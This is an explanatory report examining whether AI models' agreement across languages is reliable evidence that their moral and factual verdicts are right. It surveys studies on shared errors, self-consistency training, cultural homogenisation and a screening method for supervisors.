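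Han and colleagues also trained six small models on English and Chinese text. Including English passages paired with their Chinese translations made the models more accurate in Chinese and more consistent between the two languages. In a model trained mostly on English, 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of this paired text made it as good at Chinese as a model trained on 250 billion tokens of Chinese. Developers can therefore make a model's answers agree across languages by transferring what it learned in English, which on moral questions could include opinions from English text.

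### The same wrong answer in two languages

Counts for stronger models come from narrower tests. *FirmCORe* (2026) is a benchmark about which companies could usefully work together, and an answer is correct only if all four of its fields are right. Three recent Qwen models each gave the same wrong answer in both languages on 21.5% to 26.2% of the questions. Gemma 3 12B did so on 38.8% and gave two different wrong answers on another 43.3%. Unrelated mistakes should rarely match on all four fields.

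*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tests models on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam in both English and Hindi. The strongest models answered 67% to 79% of the questions correctly in both languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 7.0% correctly only in English and 3.6% correctly only in Hindi. If it also answered 67% to 79% correctly in both languages, it was wrong in both on between 10% and 22%, roughly three to four times the rate expected if its mistakes in the two languages were independent.

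That doesn't prove that the English and Hindi mistakes had a shared cause. Some questions are harder than others, so even two students who have never met will tend to fail the same ones. Chance-corrected agreement doesn't separate difficulty from a shared cause either, because it uses a single accuracy figure for all the questions. Giving the same wrong answer in both languages is better evidence of a shared cause than just being wrong in both, unless the question would lead anyone to that answer.

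### What the other languages add

Some mistakes appear in only one language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models in English and 13 other languages, and every model was less accurate outside English, by 3.5 points on average. The loss was about 2 points in languages such as German and Malay and more than 7 in Swahili and Tamil. The models' confidence often fell by less than their accuracy did, so a low-confidence warning would miss some of these errors. Checking the answer in a second language could catch some of them.

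*Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) put a set of school maths problems to Gemma 2 9B in 11 languages and took a vote among the answers. A vote with one answer from each language was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a vote among ten English answers. A majority vote among 11 independent voters, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 98.8% of the time. Accuracy in some of the languages was probably below 80%, and a few languages lowered the result when added, but the small gain suggests that mistakes in different languages were far from independent.

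The languages added something that further English answers didn't, and *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found the same for models acting as judges. It considered a hypothetical chooser that always picks the right judgment if any language supplies one. The chooser's accuracy kept rising as languages were added, but levelled off early when the extra judgments came from repeated runs in one language. Simple majority voting gained less from the added languages.

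The perfect chooser is a generous standard because any variation between languages can raise its score. With only two possible verdicts, a model that answered at random in enough languages would produce at least one right answer to nearly every question. To choose well, a supervisor needs a way to tell which language to trust, and has none in the daughter's case.

### Answers that a model repeats

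The most direct check of whether agreement predicts correctness used only one language. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a graduate computing course. The students had asked each question 50 times. Some questions were graduate-level science problems with four options, from the GPQA test, and others were competition maths problems with whole-number answers.

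Ding measured how strongly the share of matching answers correlated with the majority answer being right. The rank correlation would be 1 if the most repeated answers were always the likeliest to be right, and 0 if there were no connection. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, which is positive but much weaker than a supervisor would want.

On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results. The answer was wrong in 48% of those results and in 52% of all its results, so strong agreement barely improved the odds of a correct answer. GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong versus 42% overall.

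Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases. Both models tested this way chose option D about 15% of the time, when an even spread would be 25%. A test that lists "wrong" and "not wrong" in the same order in every language could inflate agreement in the same way.

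The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed version of each model. The full model's answers again agreed more often than the mini model's (89% against 82%) but were no more accurate. The sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation. The answer key may also be wrong for some of the science questions, which would make the model look worse than it is.

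GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models have since replaced it. A small check that asked three of Anthropic's Claude models 48 science questions ten times each gave a more mixed result. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong and the correlation was 0.74. For the more powerful Claude Opus 4.7, 36% were wrong and the correlation was 0.44. How well self-agreement indicates a correct answer seems to depend on the model, and neither price nor reputation reliably predicts it.

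Two runs in the same language have more in common than two runs in different languages, including the exact wording of the prompt. Agreement across languages should therefore be somewhat better evidence than the same-language agreement Ding studied, though we can't tell from his data how much better.

### Mistakes that different models share

Mistakes also overlap between different companies' models, which a supervisor who doubts the ten languages might turn to instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared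 with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

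Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, a task closer to normative judgment than answering exam questions. For two typical models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the researchers' own correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret, because an unusual human rating would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

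Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy in 130 open models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher chance-corrected agreement, and harder questions explained little of this increase. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the suspicion that such training is a shared source of mistakes.

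Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Goel and colleagues had one model mark another's answers without a key, each of the nine judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. Testers who can't grade moral verdicts sometimes have a model do it, and a judge that shares the tested model's outlook will probably mark few of its verdicts wrong.

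Several 2026 studies suggest that stronger models still share mistakes:

- Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as the errors of Google's Gemini models with one another (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open model was only 0.07.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3.
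- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. That was far more than the correlations between pairs of models predicted, and taking only one model from each company didn't close the gap.

The forecasting figure may exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction and because the human comparison comes from different questions. The third result rests on few events, and a faulty answer key would make all 15 models look wrong together. If the result holds, though, a panel's unanimous verdicts are more likely to be wrong than a tester would calculate from how often pairs of its members err together.

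In Hossain and colleagues' results, the most independent second opinion came from a less accurate model, whose agreement is weaker evidence because it is wrong more often. A less accurate model that makes different mistakes can still be a better check than a more accurate one that repeats the first model's mistakes.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use agreement as a training signal. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this for school maths with three Qwen 2.5 models, using 1,000 English questions and no answer key. The model first translated each question into the other languages. It then answered each version 32 times, and the training rewarded an answer according to how common it was in the whole pool:

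reward = log(share of answers in all languages that match this one)

Suppose the pool holds 320 answers and 200 of them are "18". An answer of "18" in any language gets a reward of log(0.625), about −0.47. An answer that appears only 16 times gets log(0.05), about −3.0. The model learns to give the most common answer whatever the language of the question.

On a separate set of maths problems with known answers, average accuracy across 11 languages rose by 7.8 percentage points for the smallest model, 15.1 for the middle one and 21.7 for the largest. The largest model's accuracy in Russian rose from 44.0% to 88.4%. Accuracy fell in some languages, including Swahili for the middle model (19.8% to 17.6%) and English for the smallest (52.4% to 50.3%).

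Most of the gain came from comparing languages. When Elhady and colleagues rewarded the middle model only for agreeing with itself within each language, it gained 4.6 points. It gained about 15 points when the target was the pooled answers, and 16.8 when the target was the English answers.

Agreement and accuracy rose together here, which is the best evidence in favour of the cross-lingual test. But maths problems suit the method unusually well. A wrong calculation can produce almost any number, so wrong answers are less likely to match than right ones. The middle model was also far better in English than in any other language, so copying its English answers was a good policy. Where the most common answer is wrong, the same reward would teach the model to give that answer more often and in more languages.

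When a moral case has only two possible verdicts, all wrong answers are the same, and nobody can show that the most common verdict is the right one. Elhady and colleagues leave tasks without checkable answers to future work. If a developer applied the method to family disputes, training would push the model towards whichever verdict on the daughter was already most common in its answers. Ten matching answers would then be mainly evidence that the training had worked.

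## How a one-sided view comes out the same in every language

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can spread a single view to all its languages. So can the web pages it learned from, the people who rated its answers and the guidelines its developer wrote, usually without anyone intending it. Suppose most English-language advice columnists think a grown daughter may run her own life as long as her father is safe and well looked after. A model that picked up this view could find the daughter blameless in Swahili and Korean for the same reason as in English, whatever most Swahili and Korean speakers think.

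The AI system's verdicts would then be homogenised judgments, which differ less across languages than the judgments of the people who speak them. The cross-lingual test can't detect this because it doesn't include their judgments. Several researchers have compared models' answers with speakers' answers.

### What the training text contributes

Developers take much of a model's training text from the web, where English has by far the largest share. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) ranks languages by their share of an early 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Spanish had 4.47%, Indonesian 1.01% and Persian 0.88%, while Korean, Arabic and Greek each had less than 1%. The five other than Spanish together made up less than 5% of the archive, although several hundred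 million people speak them.

One per cent of such an archive is still a lot of text, and some of it will discuss ageing parents. But where a model's training data includes little Persian text on a subject, the model may fall back on what it learned in English. Some models tend to represent other languages internally in an English-like form, which may contribute to this. Vicario and colleagues add that some cultures have put much less of their writing online than others.

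Farid and colleagues looked for the source of a model's moral reasoning in its training text. They chose OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model with publicly searchable training text, and looked for phrases in its answers that also appeared there word for word. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers belonged to such phrases, so the model was mostly not copying. The matching web pages were usually in the language of the answer (89% for Chinese answers and 85% for Spanish). For Arabic and Hindi answers, however, most of the ten most common web addresses were in English.

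This is weak evidence that each language draws on its own sources, because a search for a Hindi phrase will nearly always return Hindi pages. If the model learned an opinion from English text and expressed it in Hindi, the two passages would share no phrases, and the search would miss the English source. Farid and colleagues also warn that a matching page need not have caused the answer.

A model trained on much less English would be a better test, because if it reached the same verdicts as the others, English text would be a less likely cause of the agreement. The nearest evidence comes from Barmettler, who gave 66 models a German-language political questionnaire of 75 questions used by Swiss voters. Chinese and Western models took similar positions, and a developer's country didn't predict its models' positions. Barmettler takes this as a reason to doubt that training text caused the convergence.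 That inference is weak if Chinese developers also train on a lot of English web text, as they probably do.

### Ratings and guidelines written once

Developers also train models on examples of good replies and on raters' preferences, and a developer that has these mainly in English can translate them. The translated data still records the original raters' preferences. If a rater in Ohio preferred the reply that told a daughter not to feel guilty, the Hindi version of that comparison will train the model to reassure daughters in Hindi too.

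Resck and colleagues reviewed methods for making a model's answers agree across languages and found that most treat answers in English or another dominant language as the reference for the rest. This makes sense for school maths, where the English answers are often better, but on questions of family duty it makes an English-centred view the target.

Barmettler considers preference training the leading explanation for why models converge. In his data, 19 leading models from different families agreed with one another on 92.3% of the questionnaire on average, while Swiss politicians in the same party agreed on 88.6%. Other researchers have found that models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. But a shared lean can depend on how the question is put. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire's general policy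 proposals, but on actual Swiss laws most models agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. So a model might favour personal freedom when asked about principles but not when asked about the daughter.

Developers' guidelines can also give a model the same view in every language. Suppose a developer writes a guideline once, probably in English, telling the model to respect adults' choices about their own lives. The model then clears the daughter everywhere, including in places where people would start from her father's claim on her.

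The evidence on how evenly such rules apply is mixed. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) ran 12 prompts three times each in six European languages on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. She found that the model tended to give a culturally neutral template where a speaker might expect content specific to their culture. It did adapt its style, for example by using imagery typical of Romanian literature in Romanian stories. Baluta judged all the answers herself and didn't ask for moral verdicts, so her study is only weak evidence about cases like the daughter's.

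A model can also apply a rule unevenly across languages. When Barmettler gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only short summaries of Swiss laws and asked how to vote on them, it refused 98% of the time in German and 54% in Romansh. If a rule against taking political sides caused these refusals, the model followed it much less strictly in Romansh, the smaller language.

### Training for agreement on cultural questions

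Some developers may train directly for agreement across languages. Resck and colleagues did so with questions about everyday life that have no single correct answer. Their aim was reasonable, because the language of a question can override what users say about themselves. For example, a user tells a model that he is British and asks a question about literature. The model answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

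Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same multiple-choice question, without naming a country, in eight languages.
2. Take the option that the most languages chose, provided that at least two chose it and no other option tied with it.
3. For each language, pair this option with a rejected one. If the language gave a different answer, that answer is the rejected one. Otherwise, pick another option at random.
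4. Adjust the model's weights so that it prefers the chosen option to the rejected one in every language.

They also limited how often the languages that usually agreed with the majority could outnumber the others in the training data. The table gives the results for three models, and each cell shows the figure before and after training. Agreement is a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts an unusable answer as a disagreement. The next column shows how often the model's answer fitted the user's country when the user named one, and the last shows its accuracy on questions about the eight countries' cultures.

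| Model | Agreement across eight languages | Answers that fit the user's country | Accuracy on cultural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

Agreement rose in all three models, but the Llama model became worse at answering for the user's country and at answering questions about different cultures. A softer version of the training, which didn't require a single answer, recovered most of that loss. A tester who measured only agreement would have recorded an improvement in all three.

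The majority answers also leaned towards the United States. The share associated with it was up to 4.1 percentage points higher than in the untrained models' own answers. After training on these answers, no country's share of the models' answers had moved by more than 1.2 points, so the models mostly didn't pick up the lean. That is reassuring, but the test covered only 79 underlying questions and three fairly small models.

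Resck and colleagues warn that others could misuse the method by "imposing one culture's answers across all languages". They recommend it only when the user's stated identity determines which culture the answer should fit, and they advise developers to check which countries a model's answers favour before releasing it. They also say that adapting answers to the language is often appropriate when users state no identity. But their training questions state no identity, so the training also discourages variation they consider legitimate.

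As with the maths training, later agreement is then partly a product of the training. Suppose a model would clear the daughter in five languages and condemn her in three. The method would make "not wrong" the preferred answer in all eight, and a later tester might then find perfect agreement. If the model's original judgments were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the five-to-three majority would be right 84.5% of the time. A tester who mistook the eight matching answers for independent judgments would put the figure at 99.9%. The tester would not see the three dissenting answers, which would have been the most useful evidence.

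### Early studies of moral differences between languages

The first studies to ask whether models impose English morality on other languages mostly found variation. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a psychological questionnaire that measures how much a person values care, equality, reward in proportion to effort, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model rated how well 36 statements described it, 100 times in each of eight languages. The scores depended on both the language and the model, and Aksoy concluded that models don't impose English moral norms universally.

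That conclusion is stronger than the results support. When Aksoy compared languages in pairs, most of the differences between English and another language were not statistically significant, with Spanish the main exception. An English-centred model would also give similar answers in English and other languages. The models' scores were steadiest and closest to people's in English, and furthest from people's in Arabic and Japanese. So the variation between languages didn't reliably bring the models' scores closer to those of each language's speakers.

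*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* found little sign that models match human preferences better in English. It compared models with people on which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, measuring six preferences, such as saving the young over the old. Most models matched human preferences no better in widely spoken languages than in others. Llama 3.1 70B, the best match overall, was closer to human preferences in Chinese than in English (a distance of 0.38 against 0.58, where 0 is a perfect match and the maximum is about 2.45).

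The worst-fitting model, GPT-4o-mini, often turned a preference into an absolute rule. For example, it always saved humans over pets, while people only usually did. This can make judgments more alike across languages without any bias towards English. If 60% of people in one country and 90% in another would save the younger person, a model that always gives the majority's answer will choose the younger person in both countries' languages. Its answer matches the majority in each country, but the difference between the countries disappears.

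### Comparing a model with the World Values Survey

Vicario and colleagues tested directly for homogenised judgments by comparing GPT-4o-mini's answers with those in two large opinion surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Both ask people how far they think various actions can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers used 13 actions that appear in both, including tax cheating, divorce and the death penalty. They asked the model about each action in the wording and languages that interviewers used in each country, and averaged ten answers. Where a country's interviews used several languages, they weighted the answers accordingly, so the model's score for Canada is 77% its English answer and 23% its French one.

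They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was:

distance = √(average over the actions of (score in country A − score in country B)²)

The distance between countries was calculated once from people's answers and once from the model's. Suppose people rate divorce at 8 in one country and 4 in another, while the model's answers for the two are 7 and 6. On that question alone, the distance is 4 for people and 1 for the model.

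The model's answers placed Western countries closer to much of the rest of the world than people's answers did. Distances among Western countries, and among the others, tended to be slightly larger. The model's answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues chart the changes but don't give an average, so it is hard to say how much the gap between Western countries and the others shrank.

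The study's design guarantees some of this uniformity, because the model has only one set of answers per language. Twelve Latin American countries and territories that used only Spanish in their surveys therefore all get the same scores. Spain, where 95% of interviews were in Spanish, gets almost the same scores as Mexico, however different Spaniards and Mexicans are. This is partly an artefact, because a real user in Mexico might mention where they live, but one who doesn't would get the same answers as someone in Spain.

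The results also varied by subject, as the table shows.

| Subject | People's answers | GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cheating, fare dodging, false benefit claims, bribery | Low acceptance, including in several non-Western countries | Almost total condemnation, with little variation |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Large differences, with more acceptance in Western countries | Close together, near the Western range |
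| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Large differences both inside and outside the West | More accepting than non-Western publics, with no consistent gap from Western ones |
| Political violence | Low acceptance everywhere | More accepting, and more varied between countries |

The gap between Western and other countries shrank mostly because of the second row. A high agreement score on abortion or divorce would therefore be poor evidence that the model had considered different communities' views. The pattern reversed on political violence, where people in different countries broadly agreed but the model's answers did not. Disagreement between languages on that topic would reflect differences that the model had added.

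Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of these gaps. They report negative gaps outside the West for both the second and third rows, but they interpret a negative gap as the model being stricter than local people on abortion and the other personal matters, and as the model being more accepting on suicide, prostitution and the death penalty.

The paper's appendix defines the gap as the survey score minus the model's score, so a negative gap should mean that the model is more accepting. The paper's discussion supports this reading for personal matters too. Western publics accept these behaviours more than others do, and the model's answers cluster near the Western range, so the model should be more accepting than publics outside the West. However, the definition doesn't fit the first row, where the paper also calls the gaps negative although the model is clearly stricter.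 The most likely reading is that GPT-4o-mini was more permissive than non-Western publics on both subjects, but the paper leaves some doubt.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Vicario and colleagues chose it because many people had used models of its generation.

### Similar reasoning behind different verdicts

A model can have the same outlook in every language and still give different verdicts. Farid and colleagues found that the verdicts of 13 open models differed greatly between Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They then had another model score the explanations of the most accurate one, Qwen 3.5 27B, against ten ethical theories.

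Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, had the most weight in five of the six languages, with between 38% and 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, came first with 38%. Divine command theory, according to which an act is right because God commands it, never had more than 3%, even in Arabic. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model used much the same reasoning in most languages and only partly reproduced the traditions of the people who speak them.

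The finding rests on one model's explanations and another model's scoring. An expert checked the scoring of 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi, and mostly agreed with it. The fixed list of ten theories could also make the languages look more alike than they are, because the scorer has to assign each argument to a theory on the list even when none fits.

Farid and colleagues also used UniMoral, a set of dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged. These speakers had completed a questionnaire about their moral values, so the researchers could check whether those values predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values was a statistically significant predictor. How much people cared about preventing harm didn't predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

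So the differences between languages don't seem to come from the models adopting local values. Many may come from weaker skill in some languages. If so, improving a model's Hindi would remove some of the disagreements between its Hindi answers and its answers in other languages, leaving the outlook they already shared. Agreement would rise, and a supervisor might conclude that the model had become better at judging Hindi speakers' problems when it had only become better at expressing that outlook in Hindi.

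### One answer in a divided country

Switzerland's German-speaking and French-speaking regions often vote differently, but in Barmettler's study GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on all but one of the 48 votes. Whenever most French speakers vote one way and most German speakers the other, a model that gives the same answer in both languages must disagree with one of the two majorities.

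The models whose answers varied by language didn't follow regional voting either. For each vote, Barmettler compared the gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons with the gap between the models' German and French answers. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.231) and not statistically significant (p = 0.114). With only 48 votes, the test had about a 55% chance of detecting a real correlation of 0.3, so a weak link remains possible. Mistral Large, the most variable model, voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, 19% in French and 82% in Romansh, after refusing 42% of the Romansh questions. The jump in Romansh is hard to explain as sensitivity to Romansh opinion.

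GPT-5.4's answers in German matched the national result on 47 of the 48 votes. Since its answers hardly changed with language, its French answers must have matched on at least 46. So when French-speaking Switzerland was outvoted, a French speaker who asked the model how to vote would nearly always have got the winning side's answer. The view the model gave in both languages was the national majority's, which need not have anything to do with English.

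GPT-5.4 may have memorised the results, which newspapers reported and which are the same in every language. Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for his comparison with the popular vote. To test for it, he checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release and found no significant drop. But there were only eight later votes for each of the two models he describes in detail, Llama 4 Maverick and Cohere's Command A. If GPT-5.4 was recalling results, a supervisor can learn very little about its political judgment from its agreement across languages.

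### When a pull towards English corrects errors

A model that applies its English verdicts in other languages could sometimes give speakers of those languages better answers. In Farid and colleagues' study, models matched the UniMoral judgments best in English and worst in Hindi. The table gives their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1 and take account of how common each verdict is.

| Language | F1 against that language's own speakers |
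|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The Hindi score is very low. If there are two possible verdicts and people choose each half the time, a model that always gave the same verdict would score 0.33. The Hindi answers may therefore reflect hardly any judgment of the individual cases, and if so, almost any competent view would improve on them.

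But these scores don't show that English verdicts would suit Hindi speakers. Each language's answers were scored against its own speakers' judgments, so the English score of 0.75 measures only how well the English answers match English speakers' judgments. The missing experiment would give the models the Hindi dilemmas in English and score their answers against Hindi speakers' judgments.

The closest evidence comes from dilemmas that Chinese annotators judged. Models matched those annotators slightly better when answering in English than in Chinese, and best in Russian, though with an F1 of only 0.51. Answering in Russian is unlikely to give models a special understanding of Chinese morals, so small differences between languages on this test probably don't mean much. Still, the result suggests that answering in a community's own language doesn't guarantee a better fit with its judgments.

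Suppose a model's Hindi verdicts match Hindi speakers' judgments half the time, no better than a coin toss, while its English verdicts on the same cases match them 65% of the time. If the Hindi verdicts are random, the two languages disagree on about half the cases, and each disagreement shows the tester that one verdict is wrong. Making the Hindi verdicts copy the English ones raises their match with Hindi speakers' judgments from 50% to 65%, a real gain. But it also removes every disagreement, so the 35% of cases where the English verdicts don't match those judgments now pass the test.

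A developer could reasonably accept this trade, especially if the Hindi answers were close to random. But it should then check the remaining cases another way, such as by asking Hindi speakers, because comparing the model's answers across languages will no longer reveal them.

### Public opinion and shared norms

A model whose answers differ from a population's survey answers isn't necessarily wrong. Farid and colleagues say that matching a community's values doesn't establish a correct moral position for that community, and *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* treats its 40 million human responses as a description of what people prefer, not as a guide to how systems should act. Someone who believes moral truths hold everywhere could think GPT-4o-mini was right to be more accepting of homosexuality than many publics are, and so see the shrinking distances between countries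 as an improvement.

Even someone who thinks a community's own judgment is the right standard may not want to measure it by a survey average. People answer survey questions quickly and might answer differently after reflection. An average can also hide a divided public. If half a country rates divorce at 1 and the other half at 9, a model that answers 5 matches the average exactly but gives an answer that nobody in the survey chose.

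Comparing a model's answers with surveys is therefore more useful for showing the limits of agreement across languages than for identifying mistaken verdicts. When a model gives the same answer about abortion in ten languages and the people who speak them disagree, its ten answers can't be taken as the consent of ten communities.

People in different countries sometimes do agree. In Vicario and colleagues' surveys, people in many Western and non-Western countries gave bribery and tax cheating low ratings, and the model condemned both in every language. Part of that agreement probably reflects shared norms, but the model was stricter than the public in most countries and left almost no room for exceptions.

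To find out which situation applies to the daughter, a tester would have to ask people. If samples of speakers in all ten languages mostly cleared her, the model's ten matching answers would at least fit a norm those communities share. If Korean speakers mostly condemned her and Swedish speakers mostly cleared her, the same ten answers would be a homogenised judgment, and the Korean answer would need some justification other than its agreement with the Swedish one.

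## When agreement helps in supervising systems stronger than their supervisors

A supervisor who receives thousands of verdicts from a system cannot survey speakers of ten languages about each one, and so needs an easier way to decide which to accept and which to investigate. Agreement across languages can help with this decision if several conditions hold.

### Conditions for relying on agreement

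Agreement across languages helps only if the right answer is the same in every language tested. Otherwise, the check can pass a wrong answer. For example, if a system is asked whether a father may leave his daughter nothing in his will, a plain "yes" in both English and French would mislead someone in Lyon, because French law reserves part of an estate for the children.

The translations have to be accurate. A poor translation usually causes a false alarm, which only wastes time, but it can also cause false agreement. If the English draft says that the father "asked to stay with" his daughter, a translator may take this to mean a short visit and write "visit" in the other nine versions. If the model reads the English the same way, all ten answers will agree about a case the tester never meant to ask about.

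The tester also has to read the replies correctly, which can go wrong even in maths. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave models the same school problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and marked the answers with a program that accepted only an exact match. It rejected 64.2% of the correct Japanese answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, but only 12.2% of its correct English answers and 7.3% of its correct Chinese ones. In 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese answers, the model had put the number in angle brackets. A tester who compared the raw text of such answers would mistake differences in punctuation for disagreements.

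Agreement is most useful when a model tends to go wrong in one language at a time. Zhou and colleagues had models answer each problem several times, and often the most common reply was wrong even though the right answer was among the others. They then chose among the replies in one language by how much support each had in the other languages, without using an answer key. This recovered 55% of the accuracy that Qwen3-8B had lost by taking the most common reply, and 78% for a small Llama model. More than 95% of the corrections needed support from another language.

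The same procedure would fail on a question about inheriting farmland in Kenya if the model had been trained on little Kenyan law and a great deal of English law. The Swahili and English answers could both apply the English rule, even though the question names Kenya and even if the translation is perfect. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. In *FirmCORe*, where the Qwen models often gave the same wrong answer in both languages, one of them labelled 90% of its Chinese answers as high-confidence, and 32% of those were wrong.

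For agreement to help supervisors, the developer should not have trained the model to agree with itself across languages. After such training, a Korean answer that would have exposed an English mistake may repeat it instead. Supervisors can't tell from the answers whether the model was trained this way, so they have to ask the developer.

Checks that the developer didn't train for may remain more informative, because when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for one kind of consistency, the gains didn't carry over to other kinds. A supervisor could therefore hold some checks back from training and still learn from them.

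Somebody also has to try the check on known-answer cases, because otherwise nobody can tell how many mistakes it catches. Counting matches isn't enough here. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that a model which is always wrong in two languages agrees with itself, and uses a different score:

directional consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language, given that it is right in English)

A model gets no credit on this score for repeating its mistakes. But the score leaves out every claim the model gets wrong in English, so a tester who wants to know how often the model repeats its mistakes across languages has to count those claims separately.

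The known-answer cases should also resemble the cases the supervisor cares about. Two thirds of the claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* concern twin cities, shared borders and official languages. A check could work very well on these and fail on questions of family duty. Court rulings issued after the model's training are probably the best substitute, since the model can't have memorised them. Moral cases with settled answers are harder to use, because they are usually easy, and a capable model will make few mistakes on them.

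### A screening example

In a hypothetical example, a system has given 1,000 verdicts in English, 200 of them wrong. A tester repeats each case in nine other languages and flags it if any language disagrees. The check flags 90% of the language-specific errors and none of the shared errors. It also flags 10% of the correct verdicts, because the system sometimes makes a mistake in another language when its English verdict is right. The supervisor accepts everything the check doesn't flag. The table shows the results if 120 or 180 of the 200 errors are shared.

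| | 120 shared errors | 180 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language-specific errors | 80 | 20 |
| Errors flagged | 72 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Verdicts accepted | 848 | 902 |
| Errors among accepted verdicts | 128 | 182 |
| Error rate among accepted verdicts | 15.1% | 20.2% |

With 120 shared errors, the check lowers the error rate from 20% to 15.1%. With 180, the rate is 20.2%, because the check flags 9% of the wrong verdicts (18 of 200) but 10% of the correct ones. The check lowers the error rate only if it flags a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the correct ones. On these assumptions, it stops helping once about 178 of the 200 errors are shared.

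The supervisor sees 152 flags in the first case and 98 in the second. If they treat fewer disagreements as a sign of a better system, they will prefer the system whose accepted verdicts are worse.

Reviewing the flagged verdicts helps more than setting them aside. If reviewers correct every flagged error, 12.8% of the 1,000 verdicts remain wrong in the first case and 18.2% in the second. In the first case, 47% of the flagged verdicts are wrong, so reviewers find 72 errors by reading 152 verdicts, compared with about 30 if they read 152 at random. In the second case, only 18% of the flagged verdicts are wrong, and reviewers would find slightly more errors by choosing verdicts at random.

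These figures assume that reviewers are always right, but supervisors of a stronger system are not. If they judge each flagged case afresh and are right 80% of the time, as often as the system itself, the overall error rate would be 15.8% in the first scenario and 20.2% in the second. Reviewers can still settle some disagreements without being good judges of the case. They can find a mistranslated clause, a missing country or a reply the tester misread, and then ask again.

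A supervisor should also review some of the verdicts that the check accepted. In the first case, a random sample of 100 accepted verdicts would contain about 15 errors, nearly all of them shared across the languages. If reviewers can recognise at least some of these, they can estimate how many errors the languages share, which they can't do from the flags.

### How the check changes as systems improve

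Stronger models tend to be more consistent. Fluri and colleagues found that strong violations of consistency fell from 52.6% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9% with GPT-4 for questions and their opposites, and from 30.8% to 12.5% for paraphrases. Their chess engine also became more consistent when it searched more positions before each evaluation, but an eightfold increase in search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Across chess engines of different designs, consistency didn't necessarily match playing strength.

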